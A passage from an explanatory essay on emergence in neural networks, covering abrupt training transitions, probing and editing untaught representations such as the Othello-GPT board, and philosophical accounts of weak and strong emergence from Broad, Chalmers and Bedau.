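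Nobody has tested this on language models. Truong and Truong call it a hypothesis and leave its verification at scale to future work. Their own experiments cover modular arithmetic and three image datasets, and the predicted relation between delay and weight decay held only for the arithmetic. On two of the image datasets, the expected switch to better features did not occur. The theory also contradicts itself, because its definitions require the shortcut to have the larger parameters, but the passage on language models gives it the smaller ones. With smaller parameters, the logarithm would be negative and the formula would predict no delay.

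Another problem with the comparison to grokking is that grokking depends on a gap between performance on seen and unseen examples, which other sudden gains lack. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes such gains in networks that see each example only once, and Baherwani and colleagues classify what they observed as abrupt learning, not grokking. The conjecture could still be true, since a shortcut doesn't have to consist of memorised examples, but grokking experiments would then be weak evidence for it.

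Models with between 70 million and a billion parameters would be enough to test the idea by checking two of Truong and Truong's predictions. The first is that stronger weight decay should lower the model size at which an ability appears. The second is that the parameters should peak in magnitude and start to shrink before accuracy jumps.

### Where the two meanings come apart

The evidence for a causal link is strongest for the copying task in Pythia. In the same runs, performance improved abruptly during training, larger models improved earlier, and the larger finished models had a higher success rate. An intervention also links the improvement to attention. Du and colleagues' loss threshold is consistent with a causal link too, since a smaller model can reach it by training longer. But scores rose only gradually beyond it, so crossing such a threshold need not involve a sudden gain.

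Either kind of jump can also occur without the other. Induction heads form abruptly during training, but in the same early window in models of very different sizes, so comparing the finished models shows no jump. Conversely, Zhao and colleagues found that one-layer networks never learned to add 40-digit numbers, however wide they were, even though they were perfect at the lengths they were trained on. Adding layers made success possible, which is a difference in what the architecture can learn, whatever the training curves look like. A jump in exact-match scores on long answers may not require an abrupt change in any network, either during training or between sizes.

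Researchers identify emergent abilities by comparing finished models of different sizes, so their results depend on when training stopped and how many seeds they used. They identify a training transition by following one model through training. If a 14-million-parameter model cannot copy a string at step 143,000, it may be too small for the task, may have needed more steps, or may have had an unlucky seed. Researchers would need longer runs with more seeds to tell which.

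## What does it mean for a representation to form without being taught?

Suppose someone trains a network to sort photographs into cats and dogs. A unit that responds to cats is a taught representation because the labels name cats, but a unit that responds to collars is untaught, no matter how gradually it developed or how small the network is.

### From edges to sentiment

This use of "emergence" is much older than the debate over emergent abilities. In 1996, the vision scientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field wrote a program that described small patches of nature photographs as sums of basic patterns. It adjusted the patterns to reconstruct each patch accurately while using only a few of them at a time, an approach called sparse coding. The resulting patterns were short, localised edges at many different angles, although nothing in the objective specified edges. Olshausen and Field compared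 the patterns with what was known about cells in the visual cortex of mammals, many of which respond to similar edges, and used the word "emergence" in their paper's title.

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, applied a related idea on a far larger scale. They trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections on ten million unlabelled images from the internet, which took three days on 1,000 machines. The network was a sparse autoencoder, meaning that it learned to reproduce each image from an internal code in which few units were active. One unit detected faces, and kept responding when the researchers shifted or resized the faces or turned the heads. The network was also sensitive to cat faces and human bodies. The researchers used labels only after this training, to find out which unit responded to what. Starting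 from the learned features, they then trained the network to sort images into 22,000 categories. It reached 15.8% accuracy, a 70% relative improvement over the previous best. This result shows that the features were useful together, but it doesn't show what the face unit contributed.

The classic case in language comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), which trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. One of the network's 4,096 units turned out to track how favourable the tone was as the text went along. A simple cut-off on this unit was enough to classify film reviews as positive or negative with 92.3% accuracy. Using all 4,096 units raised accuracy only to 92.9%, and a strong earlier method that learned from labelled reviews reached 91.9%.

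They also changed the unit to see what would happen. As Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) recount in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, they held its value fixed while the network wrote new text. At the low setting the network produced text that people judged negative, and at the high setting it produced positive text. (A later paper questioned how much the unit matters for prediction, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg consider its results unclear.)

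Mathilde Caron and colleagues reported a visual counterpart in 2021. Without using labels, they trained vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image instead of words, to give matching outputs for different crops of the same photograph. In the last layer, some attention heads concentrated on the main object and roughly traced its outline. These attention maps matched outlines drawn by people much more closely than the maps from a vision transformer trained on category labels did.

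### Three levels of evidence

Of these four cases, only the sentiment unit came with an experiment in which researchers altered the representation and saw the output change. Whether that matters depends on the claim. To show that a network has a concept, meaning a variable that it represents, uses and applies to new cases, researchers need three kinds of evidence.

1. A probe can read the variable from the network's activations.
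2. The network uses the variable, so that changing it inside the network changes the output as predicted.
3. The variable holds in new cases, on inputs unlike the training data or on tasks that the network did not train for.

Most claims start with evidence from a probe, and many have no other evidence. A probe's success is weak evidence by itself, partly because the probe may compute the answer instead of reading it from the network. A linear probe multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results. With 512 activations, it can almost always fit any labelling of 500 inputs, even one chosen by coin tosses. Testing the probe on new inputs exposes this problem, but a more flexible probe can pass that test even when the network hasn't computed the property. Suppose that a network merely stores two numbers, and a probe with a layer of its own learns to predict whether their sum is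 even. It may be right about every new pair, although the probe does the addition. One useful check, which van der Wal and colleagues made, is to train the same probe on an untrained network.

A probe may also detect something that only correlates with the variable of interest. A probe that seems to detect "this animal is dangerous" might be detecting "this animal is large". The two would give nearly the same answers on ordinary sentences, differing only for small dangerous animals such as wasps and large, usually harmless ones such as cows. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) list such spurious correlations among the weaknesses of probing, and add that probes don't show how information is arranged in the network as a whole.

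Finding exactly the right variable with a probe doesn't establish that the network uses it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg imagine a network whose later layers use only half of the activations. A probe could read a variable stored in the other half, but that variable would have no effect on the output.

A failed probe can also mislead, because the researcher may have chosen a poor label. The best example is a network that learned the board game Othello, which is also the case researchers have examined most thoroughly at all three levels.

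### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The colour of a disc therefore depends on the moves made since it was placed, and the list of legal moves depends on all the moves so far.

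*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of Othello moves. The vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each tile where players can move (the four central tiles start out filled). The input included neither the board nor the rules, and nothing in it indicated that tile C4 lies next to B4. The main training set contained 20 million games of random legal moves, from which the network could learn which moves are legal but not strategy.

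After training, the move the network rated most probable was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. There are far too many possible games to memorise. As a further check, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network only on games that didn't start with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This network's error rate was still only 0.02%.

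They looked for the board by training probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later repeated this in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, but labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These were the error rates at the best layer.

| Probe | Labels | Untrained network | Trained network |
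|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Two-layer | Black, white, empty | 25.4% | 1.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 63% | 0.4% |

The second row is the original finding. The two-layer probe is flexible enough that it might compute the board itself, but on the untrained network it did hardly better than the linear probe. The difference between 25.4% and 1.7% must therefore come from something the network learned. The first column also shows why a probe needs this comparison. An accuracy of about 75% may look impressive, but here a probe can reach it on a network with random parameters, because even a random network preserves some information about the moves it received.

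Li and colleagues concluded from the first row that the board had no simple linear form in the network. Almost all of the linear probe's errors were about colour. About 47% of tiles are occupied on average, so a probe that identified every empty tile and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be wrong 23.5% of the time, close to the linear probe's actual error rate.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed that the network does encode who owns each disc in a linear form, only not by colour. Write $r=+1$ for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and $r=-1$ for one of the opponent's, and let $t=+1$ when it is Black's turn and $t=-1$ when it is White's. The disc is black when the product

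$$c = r\,t$$

is $+1$ and white when it is $-1$. A linear probe can read $r$ if the activations carry it, but no weighted sum of $r$ and $t$ has the right sign in all four combinations. The same network therefore passes or fails the same kind of probe depending on which of two equivalent descriptions the researcher happens to try. To a person watching a game, black and white seem the obvious labels. For choosing legal moves, only the relation to the player matters, and the rules are the same for both sides.

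(Their control in the bottom left of the table is a poor one. A probe that always answers "empty" is wrong only 47% of the time, so an error of 63% suggests that something went wrong in fitting it. The comparison with an untrained network rests on the other two rows.)

Other work has reproduced the linear code. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, rebuilt the probes and used them to edit the board almost perfectly. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that probe accuracy rises from about 91% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last, and that the probe works even on a single-layer network.

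### Editing the board

For the second level of evidence, Li and colleagues took a position from a game and changed one tile of the represented board at a time. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that tile changed to a different colour. They had to repeat this in every later layer, which would otherwise use unedited information. Then they let the network finish its computation. If the edited board had, say, nine legal moves, they took the network's nine most probable moves and counted how many were illegal and how many legal ones were missing.

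Compared with the legal moves on the edited board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it, over 1,000 positions. Li and colleagues also tried 1,000 boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg got the same effect more simply by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at each layer. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction.

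The unreachable boards matter most here because they are also evidence about the third level. No training game contained such a position, so the network could not have associated these boards with particular moves. Its later layers must apply something general enough to work on boards absent from the training games.

Krakauer and colleagues nonetheless write that there is only weak evidence that the board representation is responsible for the network's legal moves. That is hard to reconcile with the edits to the representation, which reduced errors from more than two and a half to about a tenth. The edits show that the network can use the represented board, but not that it always does. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that, from about the middle of the game, the legal moves are often correct at an earlier layer than the complete board, and that this becomes more common towards the end. It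 also happens when the comparison includes only the tiles that make the moves legal. Late in a game, few tiles are empty and many of those are legal moves, so a cruder rule may be enough. Editing the board still reduced errors in late positions, though, from 1.99 to 0.11. The network apparently has more than one way to arrive at its moves, including using the board.

### The "bag of heuristics" objection

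We can know that a network represents the board and still know little about how it computes that representation. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim research report from 2024, argues that the network combines many separate local rules, whereas a programmer would write one routine that finds trapped discs and apply it everywhere.

For example, one unit in the second layer becomes active if a player has just moved on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. It then shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "belongs to the player who just moved". This is often right, because a move on A4 tends to flip discs along that row. But later layers have to correct it when it is wrong, such as when the row contained nothing to flip. The unit also applies only at that place on the board, so the same pattern one row down needs another unit.

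The report found similar specialisation where the network chooses its moves. Single units in three of the later layers detect, almost without error, three quarters of the 1,036 disc patterns that make a particular move legal. Switching off one such unit in the middle layers lowered the probability of the move by only 1.5% on average. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it doesn't.

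One reply is that the network's design limits which methods it can use. A person following a game updates the previous board after every move. Othello-GPT cannot do this for a whole game, because it has eight layers and a game can have 60 moves. The finished board for one move is available only in a late layer, after the early layers that would need it for the next move have already run. A reader commenting on the report suggested that many rules of thumb, each probably right, may be close to the best that a network of this shape can do. Another reply is that checking one general pattern at every place on the board might need about as much machinery as having a separate rule for each place.

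The objection is only about how the network computes the board, and it assumes that the network does compute one. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for rules of this kind, but it still describes the network as first updating a board and then using it to predict moves. An untaught representation does not have to come from an elegant algorithm. The network that adds modulo 113 happens to have both, but many small rules can also produce a legible and usable board. The objection does weaken the stronger claim that the network found the rules of Othello in roughly the form a person would state them.

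Not all networks that play board games rely on rules of thumb alone. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, represents good future moves, and that in some positions its choice of the next move depends on these representations.

### Does the board carry over to new tasks?

Yuan and Søgaard hoped to strengthen the case that language models trained on Othello games represent the board, without using probes. They trained seven models of different designs on the same games. When trained on the full set of random games, all of them made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, though error rates rose to about 3 to 6% when they had to predict two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's and found that the models' representations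 matched closely, with an accuracy of up to 99%. They consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier probe results.

The comparison between models seems weaker in one respect, because it uses their final hidden layers, which sit directly before the output. All seven models predict nearly the same legal moves, so these layers have to carry nearly the same information about legal moves, and they could match well even if no model represented the rest of the board. Similarity between models shows that they have learned something in common, but an intervention is a better way to find out what.

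Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested the third level more directly. They reasoned that a network that has learned the board should rely on it when learning something new from a few examples. They invented tasks in which every board had an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks further on a small set of labelled games. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that relies on the board should give all of these sequences the same label. It should also tend to treat different boards differently. Vafa and colleagues scored both tendencies, with 1 as the perfect score.

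Training on Othello did not help their transformer with this. It scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike, no better than a transformer that started from random parameters, and 0.62 for telling boards apart, compared with 0.84 for the other transformer. Four other designs improved on the first score and got worse on the second.

The networks tended to confuse boards that had the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to draw the board, it often put discs in the wrong places, but the resulting board still had the correct legal moves. The network had recovered as much of the board as it needed for its original task.

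This result is compatible with the successful edits of Othello-GPT. Editing shows that a network uses its representation of the board for the task it trained on, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network uses that representation to learn another task. Further training changes the parameters, and the network may come to rely on easier features even if the board representation is available. There is also some doubt about how well their networks had learned the game, because Vafa and colleagues give the rate of legal moves as about 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another. A network that makes an illegal move one time in ten would be a poor substitute for Othello-GPT. Still, the finding is a good reason not to assume that a representation that passes the first two levels will be available for other tasks.

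The failure was clearer in their experiment on planets. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. Then they trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Under Newton's law, the force depends on the two masses and the square of the distance. The search instead found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. For a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, it found the correct law every time.

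### Concepts in language models

Othello is convenient to study because researchers know the complete state of the board at every move. Nobody has a complete list of the variables behind ordinary text, so researchers usually study language models one concept at a time, using a few prompts.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a large set of such studies in 2025 under the title *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a stand-in whose units are easier to interpret, and traced which units influenced which. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, units associated with Texas became active before it answered Austin. When the researchers suppressed these units and substituted ones that represent California, the model answered Sacramento. This is evidence that the model uses an intermediate step it wasn't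 taught, since the prompt never mentions Texas and the training objective specifies only the next token. The researchers also found units that were active for the same idea in English, French and Chinese, which is some evidence that the concept is not tied to particular words.

However, these are selected cases. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also concluded, as Krakauer and colleagues note, that describing the model's mechanisms faithfully seems to require "an overwhelmingly large causal graph" even in simple contexts.

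Evidence from one kind of text may also not extend to others. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg discuss a 2021 language model whose activations tracked the state of a small fictional world as a text described actions in it. Researchers had tuned the model on that kind of text, and there was no evidence that it used the representation when it processed other text. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call this a *local* world model, and they suspect that general-purpose systems contain nothing more general.

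### What can "untaught" mean?

Every representation in this section formed because training changed the parameters in response to data, so the networks were taught in a broad sense. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give definitions that make the narrower sense testable. Let $x$ be the input, $z=f_1(x)$ the activations at some layer, and $y=f_2(z)$ the output. They require that a simple function $g$, such as a linear probe, can read the variable from $z$, and they add three further conditions.

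- The representation is *learned* if no equally simple function $h$ reads the variable straight from the input, so that $h(x)=g(f_1(x))$ is impossible.
- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function reads it from the output, so that $h(f_2(z))=g(z)$ is impossible.
- It is *causal* if it determines some aspect $a$ of the output, so that $a(f_2(z))=\varphi(g(z))$ for some function $\varphi$.

The second condition excludes cases in which the network is trained to predict the variable. For example, a sentiment unit is unsurprising in a network trained to classify sentiment. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add that they do not use "emergent" to mean appearing suddenly.

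The first condition excludes some of what Othello-GPT represents about the board. Whether a tile is occupied depends only on whether its token has appeared in the list of moves, so a linear function of the input can compute it. The owner of a disc depends on every later move that flipped it, and no linear function of the input can compute that. By this definition, the network learned who owns each disc but not which tiles are empty.

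The same question arises for the well-known finding that language models' activations contain a rough linear map of where places are. Counts of which words occur near each other already have some of this structure, because people tend to mention neighbouring places together. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore say that more work is needed to show that language models learned the map in their sense. Physical systems raise a similar problem. Suppose a network predicts a pendulum's next position from its earlier positions, and a probe finds the pendulum's speed in the network's activations. The speed is roughly the difference between the last two positions, so the probe could have found it in the input.

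Krakauer and colleagues make a related point about language in general, that the more information about the world the text contains, the weaker a claim of emergence becomes. The representations are still as real and useful, but we can attribute less of them to the network.

These definitions leave another ambiguity, because training can reward a network for encoding a variable that isn't labelled. Suppose that at some point in a review, the next word is "great" 90% of the time and "awful" otherwise if the review is favourable, and the reverse if it is unfavourable. Suppose also that both kinds of review are equally common. A network that doesn't track the tone can do no better than give each word a probability of 50%, for an average loss of 0.69 nats, while one that does can reduce the loss to 0.33. Reviews contain many such points, and each pushes the parameters towards encoding sentiment.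 The sentiment unit was untaught in the sense that there were no sentiment labels, but encoding sentiment reduced the loss throughout training.

The other cases are similar. A few edges are an efficient way to rebuild a patch of a photograph. Responding to the object that appears in two crops of a photograph helps a network produce the same output for both. Othello-GPT could hardly have reached an error rate of 0.01% on unseen games without computing, in some form, what the legal moves depend on, so it isn't surprising that its activations held information about the board. But it took experiments to show that this information was linear and that editing it worked even for impossible boards.

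If the training objective shapes which representations form, it should also help explain which ones don't. Telling apart two boards with the same legal moves does little to improve a network's predictions of legal moves, and the networks Vafa and colleagues studied tended to blur the distinction between such boards. Similarly, Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shape of their orbits decades before Newton explained those orbits with forces. A network trained only to predict a planet's next position can presumably do so without representing forces.

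## Is anything in a neural network emergent in the philosophers' sense?

Probes and interventions can help settle whether a network has a representation it wasn't taught. Weak and strong emergence are harder to test for, because they concern whether and how a network's abilities follow from facts about its parts. Two people could agree about every parameter, activation and output of a network and still disagree about whether one of its abilities is emergent.

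### Broad's archangel

In the 1920s, biologists and philosophers argued about whether living things obey the same laws as everything else. Mechanists thought that physics and chemistry could in theory explain everything an organism does, while some of their opponents believed in an extra, non-material ingredient. In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, Broad (1925) described a third position, which he called emergence. On this view, an organism's parts and their arrangement completely determine its behaviour, with no extra ingredient, but nobody could work out the behaviour from the parts.

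Suppose a whole consists of parts $A$, $B$ and $C$ in an arrangement $R$. A property of the whole is emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from $R$ and complete knowledge of how the parts behave alone and in other kinds of whole. Philosophers now call this strong emergence. A clock doesn't have it, because someone who had never seen a clock could work out what it does from its construction and from laws of motion that also hold for other things.

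Broad points out that such a deduction always needs a law for combining the parts' separate behaviour. Even when two taps fill a tank, we are assuming that their flows add up, since each may run more slowly if they share a pipe. Forces have a general combining law, which people have checked in many kinds of system. Broad knew of no such law for chemistry, so the only way to learn the properties of silver chloride was to study silver chloride. He considered chemistry the most plausible example of emergence. Two years later, physicists began to explain chemical bonds with quantum mechanics, and chemistry no longer looked like a good example.

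Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can see atoms and never gets stuck on a calculation, to separate what is impossible to deduce from what is merely difficult. If chemistry is purely mechanical, the archangel could deduce everything in a textbook entry on ammonia except its smell. It could predict what ammonia does to the lining of the nose and to the nerves, but not that these effects come with that particular smell, unless someone told it or it had smelled ammonia.

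### Weak emergence and the glider

Modern discussions usually start from David Chalmers's definitions. In *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), he calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent with respect to a low-level domain if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from low-level truths. It is weakly emergent if truths about it are *unexpected* given the principles governing that domain. His later published wording, as quoted by Closer To Truth, a series on science and philosophy, adds to both definitions the requirement that the phenomenon arise from the low-level domain. Without this condition, last night's football results would be strongly emergent with respect to the atoms in a teapot, because they cannot be deduced from truths about those atoms.

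Chalmers takes his example of weak emergence without strong emergence from the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. A *glider* is a pattern of five living cells that develops as follows.

```
 step 0    step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
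 . # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
 . . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
 # # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
 . . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
```

After four steps the original shape reappears one cell further down and to the right. The glider is weakly emergent because most people wouldn't expect a travelling object from rules that involve only cells and their neighbours. It isn't strongly emergent, because anyone can deduce it by applying the rules, as shown in the diagram.

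Chalmers's weak emergence therefore depends on the observer. In a 1990 note that he attached to the 2002 text, he calls emergence "a psychological property" that depends on how interesting the observer finds the high-level pattern and how hard it is for them to deduce. The glider may have been weakly emergent for the first people who saw one, but perhaps not for someone who has just followed it through four steps.

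In *Weak Emergence* (1997), Bedau wanted a definition of emergence that doesn't depend on observers. He considers a system whose parts change from moment to moment according to some rule. He calls a large-scale property of the system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation, that is, by applying the rule step by step. The external conditions are the starting state, anything that enters from outside, and the outcomes of any chance events.

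On this definition, a lone glider is not weakly emergent. Once we have seen its shape return after four steps, one cell away diagonally, we know that it will be a million cells away after four million steps, without simulating them. But the R pentomino, another pattern of five cells, grows irregularly, throwing off gliders, until it settles down after 1,103 steps within an area of 51 by 109 cells. As far as anyone knew when Bedau was writing, the only way to find out whether it would grow forever was to run it.

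Bedau's criterion is whether a shortcut exists, not whether anyone has found it. If there is none for the R pentomino, even a being that calculates infinitely fast would have to run the pattern. This criterion makes it hard to know when a property qualifies. Life can imitate any computer program, so no single method can determine for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. But this result doesn't rule out a shortcut for the R pentomino in particular, and Bedau knew of no proof that one is impossible. He relies on the empirical evidence that nobody has found one.

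Some philosophers doubt that Bedau made emergence independent of the observer. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection by Wilson (2013), among others, that a definition based on what one can't derive is about our knowledge and not about the world. This seems too harsh, since the absence of a derivation shorter than a simulation would be a mathematical fact, like the absence of a largest prime number. But the definition doesn't specify how much shorter the derivation has to be, so a person has to choose the threshold.

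Bedau also accepts that weak emergence is common, and grants that even a knife's ability to slice bread might be weakly emergent relative to its molecules. Calling a neural network's ability weakly emergent therefore doesn't imply that the ability is remarkable.

### Could an output be strongly emergent?

For neural networks, we have the combining law that Broad found lacking in chemistry. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to the result, and programmers specify how the units connect. Given the weights and an input, Broad's archangel could calculate the output without ever having seen a neural network at work, and so could a person with enough time. Any behaviour that consists of outputs, such as translating French or refusing a request, therefore follows from the weights and the inputs, just as a clock's behaviour follows from its parts and their arrangement.

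Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, and rounding errors on computer chips can vary between runs. Neither makes the output strongly emergent, because the random draws and the rounding errors are low-level facts, and the archangel can deduce the output once it knows them.

Whether an answer is true or polite also depends on facts outside the network, so nobody could deduce it from the weights alone, but it doesn't arise from the weights alone either. We could widen the low-level domain to the whole physical world, but Chalmers thinks a sufficiently powerful being could deduce all the high-level facts from the physical facts and the facts about consciousness.

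He needs to add the facts about consciousness because he considers it the one clear case of strong emergence. A system is conscious, in his sense, if there is something it feels like to be that system. One of his reasons, which resembles Broad's remark about ammonia, is that a colour-blind scientist who knew everything physical about brains apparently still couldn't deduce what it is like to see red. Another is that we can coherently conceive of a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness. Even so, he thinks that brain states determine conscious states through extra laws of nature, so two identical brains in our world would have the same experiences.

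If Chalmers is right, the consciousness of any conscious neural network would be strongly emergent. His argument gives no reason to think that any network is conscious, but it does imply that we couldn't find out by studying the weights unless we knew the laws linking physical states to consciousness. The outputs couldn't tell us either, because if a network writes that it is conscious, that sentence follows from its weights and input whether or not it is true.

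Many philosophers reject these arguments, and the history of chemistry is a reason for caution, since the properties of silver chloride also once seemed impossible to deduce. Still, the cases differ. Broad thought that chemical behavior might turn out to be deducible from a substance's parts, as a clock's behavior is, but that the smell of ammonia would remain undeducible even then.

Bedau objects that strong emergence is "uncomfortably like magic" and that its defenders kept citing the same few scientific papers, by then some 25 years old. He is criticizing a version in which the whole has its own power to change what its parts do, which Chalmers's claim about consciousness doesn't require. If a neural network as a whole had this power, it would make some unit's value differ from what its inputs and weights dictate, but an engineer who found such a discrepancy would suspect a hardware fault.

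### From data to weights

That leaves weak emergence. The answer here depends on whether we ask how the data and the training rule produce the finished weights, or how the weights produce the network's behaviour.

Training fits Bedau's definition well. The parts are the parameters, the rule is the adjustment after each batch, and the external conditions are the random seed and the data. Running the training is a simulation in his sense, so the question is whether there is a shorter way to learn what the finished network will be like.

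We can predict some properties of a neural network without simulating every step of its training. In the simplified parity example from earlier, a formula gives the weights at any time, so we can calculate when the sudden improvement will come. The improvement is therefore not weakly emergent, even though it is abrupt.

Nobody knows how to predict most properties of real networks without training them. For example, when small language models learned to turn statements into questions, some six-layer models learned the correct English rule and others learned a wrong one. The only known way to find out which rule a particular random seed leads to is to train the network.

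People use scaling laws to forecast the loss of a large model from the losses of smaller ones. These laws may look like a shortcut, but researchers discovered them by observing many training runs, not by deriving them from the training rule. Bedau discusses a similar law for the Game of Life. If we run many random patterns and count how many soon produce a glider, we can estimate the probability that the next one will. He thinks such laws are compatible with weak emergence because they don't let us derive what a given pattern will do.

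### From weights to behaviour

In a trained network, the weights no longer change. A language model predicts each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers, so the simulation is short and usually takes little compute. The comparison with the R pentomino works better for long outputs, because every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. Finding out whether a model will have reached a correct proof after 10,000 tokens may require letting it write all of them.

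Claims about every possible input raise a different difficulty, because there may be too many inputs to check. A computer can confirm that a network adds correctly modulo 113 by checking all 12,769 pairs of numbers. It can't confirm that a language model never reveals a password this way, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ prompts of 100 tokens. Without a shortcut, one could derive the claim about passwords only in principle.

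Suppose researchers then find a compact algorithm in the weights, as they did for the modular-addition network, which turns addition into rotation around a circle. For Chalmers, the network's answers may stop being weakly emergent, because people who know the algorithm expect them. For Bedau, the answers were never weakly emergent relative to the weights, because the shortcut existed before anyone found it.

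However, a shortcut has to start from the weights. "Add the numbers and take the remainder" gives the right answers quickly, but it gives no reason to believe that this particular network will produce them. The analysis of the circle algorithm comes much closer because it explains how the weights make the correct answer score highest. The researchers had to run the network to find the algorithm, but we also had to run the glider for four steps to see that it repeats.

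The algorithm also explains only how the weights produce the behaviour. Nobody has derived from the seed and the data that training would produce the five frequencies this network uses. The ability may therefore be weakly emergent relative to the training set-up, but not relative to the finished weights. Other networks may have no useful shortcut even from weights to behaviour. If Othello-GPT really relies on a large collection of local rules, deriving its moves from those rules might take almost as much work as running it.

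### The case for genuine emergence

The philosopher Vladimír Havlík defends a stronger view in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* He argues that networks are emergent in the same way as complex systems in physics, chemistry and biology, and that one cannot deduce a network's ability to generalise from a description of each neuron's activity, "in principle and even more so in practice".

In one of his arguments, he applies Bedau's definition. He argues that we can't work out analytically which abilities training will produce, so we have to run the training to find out. As far as anyone knows, this seems right for the step from data to weights.

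Havlík also emphasises how sensitive training is to small differences, citing Summers and Dinneen's (2021) finding that changing a single starting weight by about $10^{-10}$ can affect the result as much as choosing all the starting weights anew. But a network's abilities may be predictable even if its weights aren't. The modular-addition network learned its task with all five seeds tested. Sensitivity matters more for properties that vary between runs, such as which grammatical rule a model learns.

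The claim that deduction is impossible in principle is much harder to defend. Havlík grants that a trained network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input. The output then follows from the weights, and we lack only a derivation short enough for a person to understand. Nobody could deduce the output from the individual neurons without knowing how they connect, but the same is true of a clock and its parts. Broad avoids this problem by letting the archangel know how the parts are arranged.

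Ordinary software can be weakly emergent, so weak emergence doesn't separate neural networks from the step-by-step programs Havlík contrasts them with. He considers the execution of such programs fully predictable, but there is no general method for telling in advance whether a program will ever stop. Bedau's argument that the Game of Life is full of weakly emergent properties relies partly on this fact.

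Havlík's objection to defining emergent abilities by scale is more convincing. If developers had only ever built large models, there would be no small ones to compare them with, but the large models would have the same abilities for the same reasons. Lu and others (2024) argue that the supposed emergent abilities come from in-context learning combined with memory and linguistic knowledge, and so are not truly emergent. Havlík replies that a prompt does nothing without the network that processes it, so we can't attribute the ability to the prompt alone. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that the ability is emergent. He thinks showing that requires looking at how information changes inside the network.

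### Predicting the whole without the details

Complexity scientists also look inside the system, but they ask whether one can predict the whole while ignoring most of what the parts do. Krakauer and colleagues connect this idea to Philip Anderson's essay "More Is Different", and take "different" to refer to the new variables and laws needed to describe a large system. Anderson was interested in how symmetry breaks. For instance, the basic laws of magnetism favour no direction in space, but the atoms in a magnet line up one way. To describe the magnet, a physicist needs a new variable, its overall magnetisation, which isn't useful for describing a single atom.

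Krakauer and colleagues require the higher-level variables to *screen off* the details. If $V_t$ stands for these variables at time $t$ and $X_t$ for the complete state of all the parts, this means that

$$P(V_{t+1}\mid V_t, X_t) = P(V_{t+1}\mid V_t).$$

Once we know $V_t$, knowing everything about the parts would not improve our prediction. For a lone glider, $V_t$ could be its position, its direction and which of its four shapes it has. We can forecast its path from these without listing any cells.

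A short description predicts what the glider will do, so the glider meets this criterion but fails Bedau's. Similarly, the modular-addition network's five frequencies predict its answers without a list of what all 512 units are doing, so the circle algorithm is evidence *for* emergence in the complexity scientists' sense. The definitions compare as follows.

| Case | Unexpected (Chalmers)? | Derivable only by simulation (Bedau)? | Compact description that predicts it (Krakauer and colleagues)? |
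|---|---|---|---|
| The path of a lone glider | Yes, at first | No | Yes |
| The R pentomino's final size | Yes | As far as anyone knows | None known |
| The modular-addition network's answers, given its weights | Yes, at first | No | Yes, largely |
| Which grammatical rule a run learns, given its data and seed | Yes | As far as anyone knows | None known |

A compact description is only the minimum requirement for emergence. Krakauer and colleagues think the word typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold.

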